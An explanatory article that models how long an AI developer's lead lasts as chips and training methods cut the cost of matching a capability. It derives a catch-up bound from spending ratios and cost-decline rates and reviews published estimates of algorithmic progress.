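# How Long an AI Lead Can Last When the Cost of Catching Up Falls: Simple Quantitative Models

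## What a lead is and why the cost of matching it falls

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their training budgets have grown steeply. Other developers reach the same level later, often for much less money, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. A lead in AI therefore shrinks unless the leader keeps improving its systems, and economists, forecasters and policy researchers have built simple models of how fast this happens. Companies care for commercial reasons, and governments care because once one developer reaches a dangerous capability, they have only until many others reach it to prepare. In these models, the leader is the first developer to reach a given capability, and a follower is one that reaches it later, usually on a smaller budget.

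The main input for both is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer uses. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model of an international pause in AI development, the economist Gan (2026) divides a laboratory's compute among research on stronger models, research on safety, and serving customers. These uses compete because a chip answering a customer's question cannot train the next model at the same time.

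Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference is running the finished model to respond to a request. A developer pays for training before the first customer arrives and for inference with every use. Because a follower has to pay for training first, most quantitative models of a lead start with that cost, although a follower that can afford to train a model may still be unable to run it on the leader's scale. The final training run is also only part of the cost of research, since most compute spending at AI companies goes on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI.

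### Months, points and dollars

A developer's lead can mean any of three quantities. The lag, or calendar lead, is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is how much better the leader's system is than the follower's at one moment, on whatever scale the tester uses. The cost of matching the leader now is what the follower would have to pay, at today's prices and with today's methods, to train a system as good as the leader's best. Months, points and dollars do not convert into one another at a fixed rate, so Gan defines the gap and the lag as separate variables. Gan also includes a variable for how many months the leader could go without improving before the follower caught up.

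On a graph of capability against time, with one line for each developer, the lag is the horizontal distance between the lines and the gap is the vertical distance. Epoch AI measured both between the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the best closed models from January to late May 2026. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The open models trailed by four months on average, or by 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

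The measured lag depends on what counts as matching. Epoch AI counted an open model as matching an older closed one if the closed one was not significantly better; requiring a strictly higher score would have made the average lag six months. The lag also depends on the capability. For cyber tasks alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

Lag and gap can move in opposite directions. Suppose the leader's best system scores 100 and the follower's scores 90, which the leader reached twelve months earlier. Two years later the leader scores 130 and the follower 115, which the leader reached only nine months earlier because it now gains 20 points a year instead of 10. The gap has widened from 10 points to 15, and the lag has shortened from twelve months to nine.

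The cost of matching the leader depends on how it gained its extra 30 points, even when the gap and the lag are the same. Suppose that training a system with a score of 100 cost $200 million at the start. If the leader gained the points from a cheaper method that other developers have since worked out, training a system with a score of 130 might now cost $100 million, so the leader has become cheaper to match even though it is further ahead in points. If it gained them from a far larger training run, matching it might cost $1 billion.

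Gan's scenario has the same property. Its capability scale runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Better models speed up research, so a leader at full speed needs about 15 months for the lower half of the scale and about 3 months for the upper half. A follower half the scale behind is therefore about 15 months behind when the leader reaches the midpoint and about 3 months behind when the leader reaches the top. These numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates, but any fixed capability gap behind an accelerating leader will shrink in time in a similar way.

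The lag can also be measured in two directions. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) separates a backward-looking question (how long ago was the leader where the follower is now?) from a forward-looking one (how long will the follower need to get to where the leader is now?). The test case was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Looking backward, it was about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on the Epoch index. Looking forward, the Chinese trend line did not reach the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, until March 2027, a lag of eleven months. The exact figures deserve little weight, because both models' scores were the commentator's own estimates and the eleven months rest on an extrapolated line. The distinction matters more, because how long today's lead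 will last is a forward-looking question, and a backward-looking lag only describes a capability the follower already has.

### Cheaper chips and better methods

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023; published at AAAI in 2025) gives two reasons why the cost of matching a fixed capability falls. One is that hardware price performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, has improved. It doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021 for machine learning chips, because manufacturers packed more transistors onto each chip and designers specialised the chips for AI, for instance by having them calculate with shorter, less precise numbers.

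The other is algorithmic efficiency, the number of operations a developer needs to reach a given performance. Pilz and colleagues take their main example from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train a classifier to 93% accuracy halved every nine months.

Gains from hardware and methods multiply. If a dollar buys twice as many operations and the method needs half as many, the cost falls to a quarter. Doubling the operations per dollar every two years cuts the cost about 1.4-fold a year, and halving the operations needed every nine months cuts it about 2.5-fold a year. Together, they cut it about 3.6-fold a year. Actual prices fell at close to that rate. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold in four years,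 or roughly 3.8-fold a year.

That agreement covers one narrow task over a period that ended years ago, so current language models need separate estimates. Pilz and colleagues give only one comparable case for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and two years later Mosaic, which sold training services, claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. That would be a little over a threefold fall in cost per year.

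### One curve, two effects

Pilz and colleagues combine both gains in a single function. An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations, which yield a performance p, so p = f(i). Because hardware and methods both improve, f(i) is higher next year than this year for any budget i. Performance here means something a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on a test set or a language model's error in predicting the next word. A capability is a task the system can carry out in the world, such as solving a coding problem. They keep the two separate because performance rises smoothly with investment, while a capability may appear quite abruptly once performance passes some level.

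On a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, an improvement in f shifts the curve left and up. The leftward shift is the access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The upward shift is the performance effect, which lets every developer, including the richest, get more performance from the same budget.

The pair of effects comes from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, who worked them out for data instead of compute. They concluded that it is only partly right to think, as many do, that firms with enormous datasets would lose their protection against smaller rivals if machine learning needed less data. Let f(d) be the performance that a firm gets from an amount of data d, and assume that more data always helps. An improvement in efficiency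 works as though each firm had more data, so a firm with d now gets f(g(d)), where g(d) is larger than d. Since more data helps, f(g(d)) is higher than f(d), which is the performance effect. If g is continuous, some amount smaller than d is now enough to produce the old f(d), which is the access effect. An improvement of this kind always brings both effects. Tucker and colleagues note that it also leaves the ranking of firms unchanged, provided that their datasets stay the same and all of them can use the same algorithms.

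To show what this means for AI developers, Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, spend a good deal but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. All three want Capability X, which a model has once its performance passes a certain level.

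The paper gives no amounts, but suppose the large investor has $100 million, the secondary actor $10 million and the individual $1 million. Suppose also that Capability X initially costs $1 billion and that its cost falls tenfold each period. At first nobody can afford it. After one period it costs $100 million and the large investor has it. The secondary actor has it after two periods and the individual after three. By then the large investor's unchanged $100 million buys a training run that would have cost $100 billion at the start, 100 times the original cost of Capability X. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a shorter account of the same model by Heim and Pilz, adds a more advanced Capability Y, which the large investor already has by the time the secondary actor reaches X. Heim and Pilz call the time between a leader reaching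 a capability and many smaller groups reproducing it the critical period.

The paper concludes that the largest spender discovers each new capability first and, as long as extra performance is worth something, keeps an advantage even as everyone else acquires the older ones. If a capability makes a new product possible, the leader may have that market almost to itself for a while. The paper's example is GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whose users found abilities in mathematics and coding that earlier models had not shown.

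Much of this conclusion is already in the premises. If more money always buys more performance, and everyone converts money into performance at the same rate, the biggest spender must come out ahead. The model gives the order in which spenders reach a given level of performance, but not the dates. It doesn't specify the slope of its curves, so estimating the length of the critical period requires figures for how much more the leader spends and how quickly the cost falls. The size of the performance advantage is also unspecified, and it shrinks if performance has a ceiling.

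### Equal access

Pilz and colleagues first assume that every actor spends the same amount in every period, has only the models it trains itself, and benefits equally from gains in efficiency. They later relax all three assumptions. Assuming constant spending understates the lead, because the biggest investors have raised their budgets fastest. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. Assuming that actors have only their own models overstates the lead, because a company that releases its model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, lets others use the model without paying to train it.

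The conclusion depends most on the assumption that leaders and followers have equal access to improvements. If followers got more out of each improvement than the leader did, their curve could rise above the leader's, and a smaller budget might then buy the better system. Pilz and colleagues mostly see leaders getting more out of improvements than followers. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about these for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread through leaks, independent rediscovery and staff who change employers. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which their teams can probably use earlier and more cheaply than outsiders.

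Epoch AI took up the same question in an April 2026 essay. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A technique that helps both sides equally leaves that ratio unchanged, so Epoch AI looked for techniques that help the poorer side more. Inventing better methods doesn't clearly do so. Scarcity pushes small laboratories to be efficient, but testing new methods takes compute, and richer companies can pay more for talent. Copying works in both directions, particularly when the poorer developer publishes its models. The exception is distillation, in the loose sense of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which may reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold. The evidence for this is patchy, and Epoch AI offers only a weak guess that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage severalfold without closing it.

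## The basic bound: spending ratio over rate of decline

A short formula supplies the dates missing from the model by Pilz and colleagues.

Suppose the leader spends L dollars to reach a capability for the first time, and the follower can spend only F. Each year, cheaper chips and better methods divide the cost of repeating the capability by a factor g, the rate of decline. After one year the cost is L/g, after two years L/g^2, and after t years L/g^t. The follower can afford the capability at the time T when the cost has come down to its budget:

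L / g^T = F

Multiplying both sides by g^T and dividing by F gives g^T = L/F. The right-hand side is the spending ratio R, so g^T = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives T ln g = ln R, and therefore:

T = ln R / ln g

T is in years because g is a yearly factor. Suppose the leader spends $1 billion, the follower has $100 million, and the cost falls threefold a year. The capability costs $333 million after one year, $111 million after two and $37 million after three, so the follower can afford it shortly after the second year ends. The formula gives T = ln 10 / ln 3, which is about 2.1 years, or 25 months.

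The formula divides a distance by a speed, both measured on a logarithmic scale of dollars. The distance between the two budgets is ln R, and the access effect lowers the price of the capability towards the smaller budget by ln g each year.

The bound follows in a few lines of algebra from the access effect and a constant rate of decline, which may be why it seems to have no canonical source. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, comes closest. It doesn't include the formula, but it lists the time needed for a tenfold improvement as about 7 years for the price performance of chips and 2.33 years for the algorithmic efficiency of language models. The second figure is T for R = 10 and g = 2.7.

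Scharre applied these rates to Chinese developers under American export controls. If the controls worked perfectly, reliance on older chips would make training about ten times as expensive for them by 2027. He expected this to delay them by only two to three years if better methods stayed widely available, because those methods alone would cut the cost of training a once-leading model tenfold in about that time. Here R = 10 comes from higher costs instead of a smaller budget, but the formula gives the same result for both.

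Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which society can prepare for what it knows bad actors will soon be able to do. The essay *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* calls it a nonproliferation window and, like the formula, makes its length depend on how fast the price performance of training improves.

Toner also distinguishes policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice to engineer smallpox, from policies aimed at the moving frontier. T applies only to a fixed capability, not to who will own the best model in a given year.

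### How the lag responds to R and g

The table gives T in months for three spending ratios and four rates of decline.

| Spending ratio | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 20 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 3 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| R = 10 | 25 | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| R = 100 | 50 | 31 | 18 | 13 |

The left-hand column is close to the rates Scharre used. The right-hand column matches the highest headline figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

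Going from R = 10 to R = 100 doubles the lag in every column. Because T depends on the logarithm of R, doubling the lag means squaring the ratio. A leader that spends $1 billion against a follower's $100 million gets a lag of 25 months at g = 3. Each further 25 months requires ten times the spending, so a lag of 50 months takes $10 billion and a lag of 75 months takes $100 billion.

Each doubling of R adds one halving time of the cost to the bound. At g = 3 the cost halves every 7.6 months, so a doubling adds 7.6 months, whether R goes from 2 to 4 or from 500 to 1,000. At g = 20 a doubling adds only 2.8 months.

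Not every model has the simple formula's constant exchange rate between money and months. In Gan's model, the follower does its own research and learns nothing from the leader. There, an 11.6-month lead over a follower with the same compute protects a pausing leader as well as a 7.3-month lead over one with half as much, or a 4.9-month lead over one with a quarter. The first halving of the follower's compute is therefore worth 4.3 months of lead, and the second is worth 2.4.

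An error in g usually matters more than an error in R. If R = 10 and g = 3, the lag is 25 months. If the true ratio is 20, the lag is 33 months, an error of about 8 months. If the true rate of decline is 6, the lag is 15 months, an error of about 10 months. When both are off by the same proportion, the error in g changes the lag more whenever g is smaller than R. The error in R matters more when costs fall very fast and the ratio is small. At R = 3 and g = 20, doubling R lengthens the lag by more than 60%, while doubling g shortens it by about a fifth.

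The stronger reason to worry about g is that nobody knows it well. A developer's budget is often known to within a factor of two or three, but MIRI's analysis puts g for the coming year at around 20, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200. For a leader with ten times the follower's compute, the lag is 40 months if g is 2 and 5 months if g is 200. If g were known to be 20, uncertainty about budgets would produce the same spread only if the compute ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 21,000.

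The formula also holds g constant. If g changes, the follower catches up when the product of the yearly factors reaches R. For example, if R is 30 and the cost falls tenfold in the first year and threefold in the second, the follower catches up in 24 months. If the cost kept falling tenfold a year, it would take about 18.

If the cost of a capability eventually stops falling, a follower with a fixed budget may never be able to afford it. This happens when the remaining fall in cost is a smaller factor than the spending ratio R. *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* assumes that a dollar buys about three times as much effective compute each year, but that gains from hardware run out at around 250-fold and gains from algorithms at around 10,000-fold. Spending ratios between serious competitors are far below those limits today, although the ratios for individuals may be close to them.

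### Growing budgets

Followers rarely stand still. Suppose the follower's budget grows by a factor f each year, where f is now simply a number and not the function that Pilz and colleagues used. After T years the follower has F × f^T, and it can afford the capability when L / g^T = F × f^T. Collecting the powers gives (g × f)^T = R, so:

T = ln R / (ln g + ln f)

A growing budget therefore has the same effect as a faster fall in cost. With R = 10 and g = 3, a follower that doubles its spending every year catches up after 15 months instead of 25, as it would with a constant budget if costs fell sixfold a year.

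Growth in the follower's resources can close a gap even if costs do not fall. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast a laboratory should advance when it is unsure how productive safety research will be, gives an example. In its main scenario, compute quadruples every year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. In the formula, g = 1 and f = 4, so a ratio of 4 takes one year to close.

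The leader's budget grows too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of the final training run of a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold since 2020. If the leader's spending grows by a factor h a year and the follower's is fixed, a capability that the leader reaches s years from now will cost L × h^s at first. The spending ratio for that capability is R × h^s, and the lag is:

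T = (ln R + s ln h) / ln g

Each year adds ln h / ln g years to the protection of the newest capability. Values for this calculation come from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), which compares the leading models with those of a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000. In the paper, the leader's investment grows 3.57-fold a year, while hardware improves 1.4-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold. The hardware and algorithm gains multiply to g = 3.9.

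Suppose the leader spends $1 billion today and the follower has a fixed $100 million. At those rates, the follower will be able to afford today's new capability in 20 months. A capability that the leader reaches a year from now will cost $3.57 billion, and the follower will be able to afford it 31 months later. For a capability that the leader reaches two years from now, the lag will be 43 months. The follower still advances, but it covers only about six months of the leader's progress in each calendar year.

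A leader can't keep raising its spending this fast indefinitely. Scharre assumed, admittedly without a firm basis, that the doubling time of frontier training costs would lengthen by 1.5 months every year. On that assumption, the final training run would cost $1.2 billion in 2027, $4.3 billion in 2030 and $12 billion in 2033. Between 2027 and 2030 the cost would grow only about 1.5-fold a year. With his rate of decline of about 3.7-fold a year, each year would then add four months of protection, compared with eleven in the example above.

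The lag lengthens only while the leader's spending grows faster than the follower's. If both budgets grow 3.57-fold a year from the same starting ratio of 10, and g is still 3.9, the ratio stays at 10 and the lag is about 10 months for every new capability, half the 20 months the fixed-budget follower needed for the first one.

### Dollars or operations

R and g have to be in the same units. If R compares dollars, g must include everything that lowers the dollar cost of a training run, which means both cheaper chips and better methods. If R compares the number of operations, g must leave out cheaper chips, because a chip's price doesn't change how many operations a training run takes.

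R can be a ratio of dollars or of compute, and the choice changes the result even when R is 10 in both cases. With the rates from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a follower that has a tenth of the leader's dollars and buys new chips every year needs 20 months to catch up. A follower whose compute stays fixed at a tenth of the leader's current level needs 27 months because it gains only from better methods. The first follower's compute grows 1.4-fold a year even though its spending is flat, so using f = 1.4 and g = 2.8 in the formula also gives 20 months.

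Scharre's report has an example of each. For operations, he projected that frontier runs would reach 10^28 by the late 2020s, and that about five more years of better algorithms would let a developer match such a model with 10^26. With R = 100 and g = 2.7, the formula gives 4.7 years. For dollars, he started from $50 million for GPT-4's final run in 2022 and applied both rates, which put the cost of a model with equivalent performance at $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026.

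Another of his examples seems to mix the two. He estimated that a developer with no access to new chips would at first have to pay over $10 billion to match a 2026 frontier model, but only around $50 million four years later, and he attributed the whole 200-fold drop to algorithms. At his rate for algorithms, one halving every 8.4 months, the cost would fall only about 50-fold in four years, to roughly $200 million, and would take more than five years to reach $50 million. Algorithms and cheaper chips together would produce a 200-fold drop in four years, but the developer in the example can't buy cheaper chips.

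### Which costs count

L could be only the price of the final training run, or also include the experiments, failed attempts and smaller runs that came before it. *Sovereign by necessity?* calls the training run "only the visible tip" of the cost.

Scharre collected some estimates of final-run and whole-project costs for older systems. Google's AlphaGo Zero cost around $3 million for the final run and $3 million to $10 million for the whole project. A single run of Google's language model T5 had a list price of about $1.3 million, and the project may have cost $10 million. For GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated $50 million for the final run, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of training at $100 million. In these examples, the project cost between one and eight times as much as the final run. At Scharre's rate of decline, doubling L lengthens the lag by 6 months, and multiplying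 L by eight lengthens it by 19 months.

This choice does not affect R if the leader and follower need the same mix of experiments and final training, because the ratio of their total spending then equals the ratio of their spending on final runs.

A follower, however, often needs fewer experiments than the leader did. The leader's success shows that the capability is reachable, and a follower that knows roughly what worked can skip many of the experiments that led nowhere. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, treats this spread of knowledge as a separate cause of falling costs, alongside better hardware and more efficient algorithms.

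Suppose the leader spent $100 million on the final run and $300 million on experiments, and the follower has $40 million in total. With g = 3, if the follower has to repeat everything, the spending ratio is 10 and the lag is 25 months. If it needs only a quarter of the experiments, the ratio is about 4.4 and the lag is 16 months. If it needs none of them, the ratio is 2.5 and the lag is 10 months. Real followers probably fall between the extremes, because they have to rediscover by trial and error whatever the leader keeps secret. Counting only the final run gives the earliest date at which a follower could catch up.

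Most measured values of g also describe the final run. MIRI's analysis, for example, compares estimates of the compute used to train finished models, so it leaves out whatever followers save on experiments. Combining such a value with an L that covers the whole project assumes that the cost of experiments falls as fast as the cost of the run. If the cost of experiments falls faster because followers can skip many of them, the formula overstates the lag.

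F has a similar problem. A leader with ten times the follower's compute does not necessarily train a model with ten times as much. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers this as an explanation for why Chinese companies still produced competitive models under American export controls, which it says affect an entire ecosystem more than an individual training run. If the leader puts a fifth of its yearly compute into one run and the follower puts in half, the ratio for that run is 4 instead of 10, and at g = 3 the lag shrinks from 25 months to 15. This leaves the follower with less compute for experiments and customers, so it may match one model and then struggle to match the next.

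F is also partly a matter of choice. In Sytsma's framework, actors weigh the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it, so a rich government with little use for a capability behaves like a poor one. If it later decides that the capability is vital and multiplies its budget by ten, a 25-month lag disappears at once, without any change in chips or methods.

### Where the bound stops applying

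Cost alone can keep a follower from training an equally capable system for at most T. The follower may take longer because it needs more than money, or it may get the capability much sooner without training anything.

If training takes three months, a follower that starts on the day it can afford the run finishes three months after T. Getting the chips may take even longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the delay in buying tens of thousands of them at very roughly half a year, and Meta waited six months for an extra 10,000 chips for one of its research clusters. A follower can avoid this delay by ordering early, but it then has to commit the money before it knows exactly when it will be able to afford the capability.

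Skilled people may be harder to get than money. Scharre thought that raising the funds for 100,000 chips might be easier than connecting them into a cluster that could train a large model. He expected some developers to be shut out because they couldn't find people to do this work, even if they could pay for everything else.

Data could be another obstacle. In the trends he collected, training compute for the largest models doubled every 7 months, while the size of language datasets doubled only every 16 months, so the largest training runs could eventually run short of data. Pilz and colleagues add that a developer that controls high-quality data could gain an advantage that cheaper compute wouldn't remove, although better algorithms also tend to reduce the amount of data needed.

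Secrecy and trade restrictions lower the follower's own g, so they can enter the formula directly. *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* points out that a developer benefits from the next generation of chips only if it can buy them, and from a better method only if someone publishes it or its own staff work it out. With R = 10, a follower that gets threefold gains a year needs 25 months, even if the leader's methods improve faster. The essay considers such barriers temporary because researchers elsewhere eventually have the same ideas.

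The formula does not account for released or stolen weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In 2023 Meta planned to license its LLaMA model only to verified researchers, but within a week it was on the message board 4chan for anyone to download. Other developers publish their models on purpose, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. Francis (2026), in an article for *Palladium* magazine, wrote that Kimi K3 performed similarly to Anthropic's Fable on benchmarks, which is a more generous comparison than scaling01's. By either comparison, an organisation with no training budget could suddenly have a model close to the best, whereas the formula predicts that it would never catch up.

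The release also raised the question of whether the developer had relied on the leader's models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, reports that on 21 July the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories found to have built their models on "theft". If a follower's model depends partly on the leader's, the follower's training bill understates what it would have cost to develop the capability independently, and the observed lag is a poor basis for estimating R.

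Falling costs also make releases and leaks more likely. Each additional developer that can afford a capability is another target for thieves and may decide to give its model away. Scharre observed that prices fall until someone willing to publish the capability can afford it. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, cost only $600,000 to train.

For everyone else, the relevant spending ratio may therefore be between the leader and the richest developer willing to publish its model. Suppose the leader spends $1 billion, costs fall threefold a year, and an individual has $10,000. The individual would wait ten and a half years to afford to train an equivalent model alone. If a company with $100 million trains one and publishes it, the wait is 25 months plus training time, and the individual pays only for the hardware to run it.

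## How fast the training cost of a fixed capability falls

The gain from cheaper chips, about 1.4-fold a year, is the less disputed of the two components of g. The other is the fall in the compute a developer needs to train a model of a given ability, and published estimates of it range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. The estimates differ partly because the data is thin and partly because researchers have measured two different things and called both "algorithmic progress".

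Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some developer has already reached, such as a score that a laboratory first achieved with 10^25 FLOP. Frontier progress is the yearly improvement in the best model a laboratory can train with a fixed budget, such as 10^25 FLOP. The bound gives the time a follower needs to repeat what the leader did, so g has to be the catch-up rate.

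Aaron Scher points out in his analysis for MIRI that catch-up progress is also easier to observe. Anyone with release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute can calculate it. Measuring frontier progress directly would require an experiment that nobody ran, such as training a model with 2012 methods and far more compute than anyone had then. Researchers estimate the result by training models of several sizes with the same methods and data, and extrapolating.

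The two rates would be equal if every new method lowered the compute requirement by the same factor at every scale. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is one reason they differ. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from for 3% of the training compute. Because a student model doesn't surpass its teacher this way, distillation lowers the compute needed to reach an existing level without raising the best level that a given amount of compute can reach. Followers, but not the leader, also move faster because the leader has shown that a capability is reachable.

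Diminishing returns have the opposite effect and would make progress look faster at the frontier. Suppose that ten times the compute gains 5 points on some scale at the frontier but 20 points lower down. A new method worth 5 points at either level then cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 at the frontier but only about 1.8 lower down. Scher was unsure how strong this effect is, because returns on practical tasks may diminish less steeply than returns in predicting text.

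*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. The training compute of the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold, which alone could account for all of the improvement in the top scores. But over the same period, the smallest training run that reached a fixed score of 15% shrank 50-fold among the ten major developers.

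### Estimates from statistical models

The best-known estimate, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well each model predicted the text in two standard collections. The compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

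This estimate is now out of date for the bound. The data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large quantities of text. Developers have since gained a great deal from the later stages, in which they train models on instructions, feedback and reasoning problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the figure, citing a 2024 study for a rate of roughly two- to sixfold a year.

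Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had to deal with the problem that most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability, C. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models of the same generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so compute should explain the differences in their scores. The average k was 0.168.

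Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If C stays fixed, ln F must therefore fall by 0.297/0.168 ≈ 1.77 a year. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year.

The result is sensitive to k because k is in an exponent. If b rises at the same speed, halving k squares the yearly factor. The first Llama generation gave a yearly factor of 5 and the second gave 4, but Llama 3.1 had a lower k and gave 20. Including uncertainty, the range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

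This method also doesn't cleanly measure either kind of progress. It tracks frontier models and excludes distilled ones, which a follower would willingly use. Including them changed the central estimate only slightly, to about 5.

In an appendix, the same team measured catch-up directly by finding later models that reached a given capability with less compute. The median reduction was around tenfold a year, and individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. The team considered this approach unreliable because so few models met its requirements. Scher thought they should have preferred it to their main estimate because it draws on more models, while the main estimate takes its crucial parameter from only 12 Llama models.

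### The cheapest model at each score

Scher's own analysis for MIRI, from December 2025, is the fullest direct measurement. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, after correcting a few entries, and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope is the catch-up rate for that score.

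| Score reached | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26-fold |
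| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000-fold |

Above 45 points, no line had more than two models, and the slopes were between 2- and 11-fold a year. The median of all the slopes is 16-fold a year, which means the cost halves every 2.9 months. Scher also took a weighted average of the logarithms, using weights he describes as subjective, with zero weight on scores of 50 and above. The result was 57-fold a year, or a halving every two months, and is the source of the 60 in the title.

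Much of the gap between the median of 16 and Scher's weighted average of 57 comes from one row, which is for a score of 45 and covers only seven months. The fitted compute falls about 300-fold over that period, and extrapolating to a year gives a 30,000-fold fall. Without that row, the weighted average would be about 25-fold a year. The row barely affects the median, so 16 is the safer summary.

He repeated the calculation with other sets of models. Using only those whose compute Epoch AI had estimated with confidence gave a median of 13 and a weighted average of 47. Using every model with any estimate gave a median of 70 and a weighted average of 55. Most variants gave results between 10 and 100.

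As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23, about one-eleventh as much, and in its reasoning mode it beat the older model. Under the 57-fold trend, a fall of this size would take 7.1 months.

That is a good match, but it comes from one pair of models, which he chose partly because both were near the frontier of compute efficiency. The newer model also generated about seven times as much text to complete the benchmarks. At his preferred prices, the whole test cost $38 to run on the newer model and $3.40 on the older one. He found that the two base models, without reasoning, had very similar abilities.

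### Outliers, noise and reasoning models

A single odd model can distort a line fitted to the cheapest model at each score. Scher therefore removed the models on each line one at a time, recalculated which models were cheapest, and refitted the line. For a score of 30, the yearly rate stayed between 14-fold and 26-fold. For a score of 10, which had only three models, it ranged from 1.15-fold to ten-million-fold. Apart from that line, no single removal pushed any of the nine lines below about 8-fold a year. The test supports the claim that catch-up was much faster than threefold a year, but it gives far less support to any particular higher number.

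Removing models one at a time can't detect a bias that many models share. A commenter on the analysis argued that it relied on Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, two models whose developers, he believed, had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weak methods. He thought these models were easy to catch up with, while catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would be harder, and he suggested reporting two separate rates. Scher reran the analysis without the two models and got a median of 16 again and a weighted average of 44. The commenter withdrew the claim that they drove the results, but he still thought the spread of the slopes showed that the method was unreliable.

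His suggestion of two rates still matters for the bound. A wasteful first run raises both L, the leader's spending, and the measured fall in cost afterwards. If someone takes g from the followers of Grok 3 and L from a more efficient laboratory, the formula will give too short a lag. Many models from the leading American companies are also missing from the data, as Scher accepted, because those companies publish little about their training compute. OpenAI's o1, for example, would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute, which would make the slope for that level less steep.

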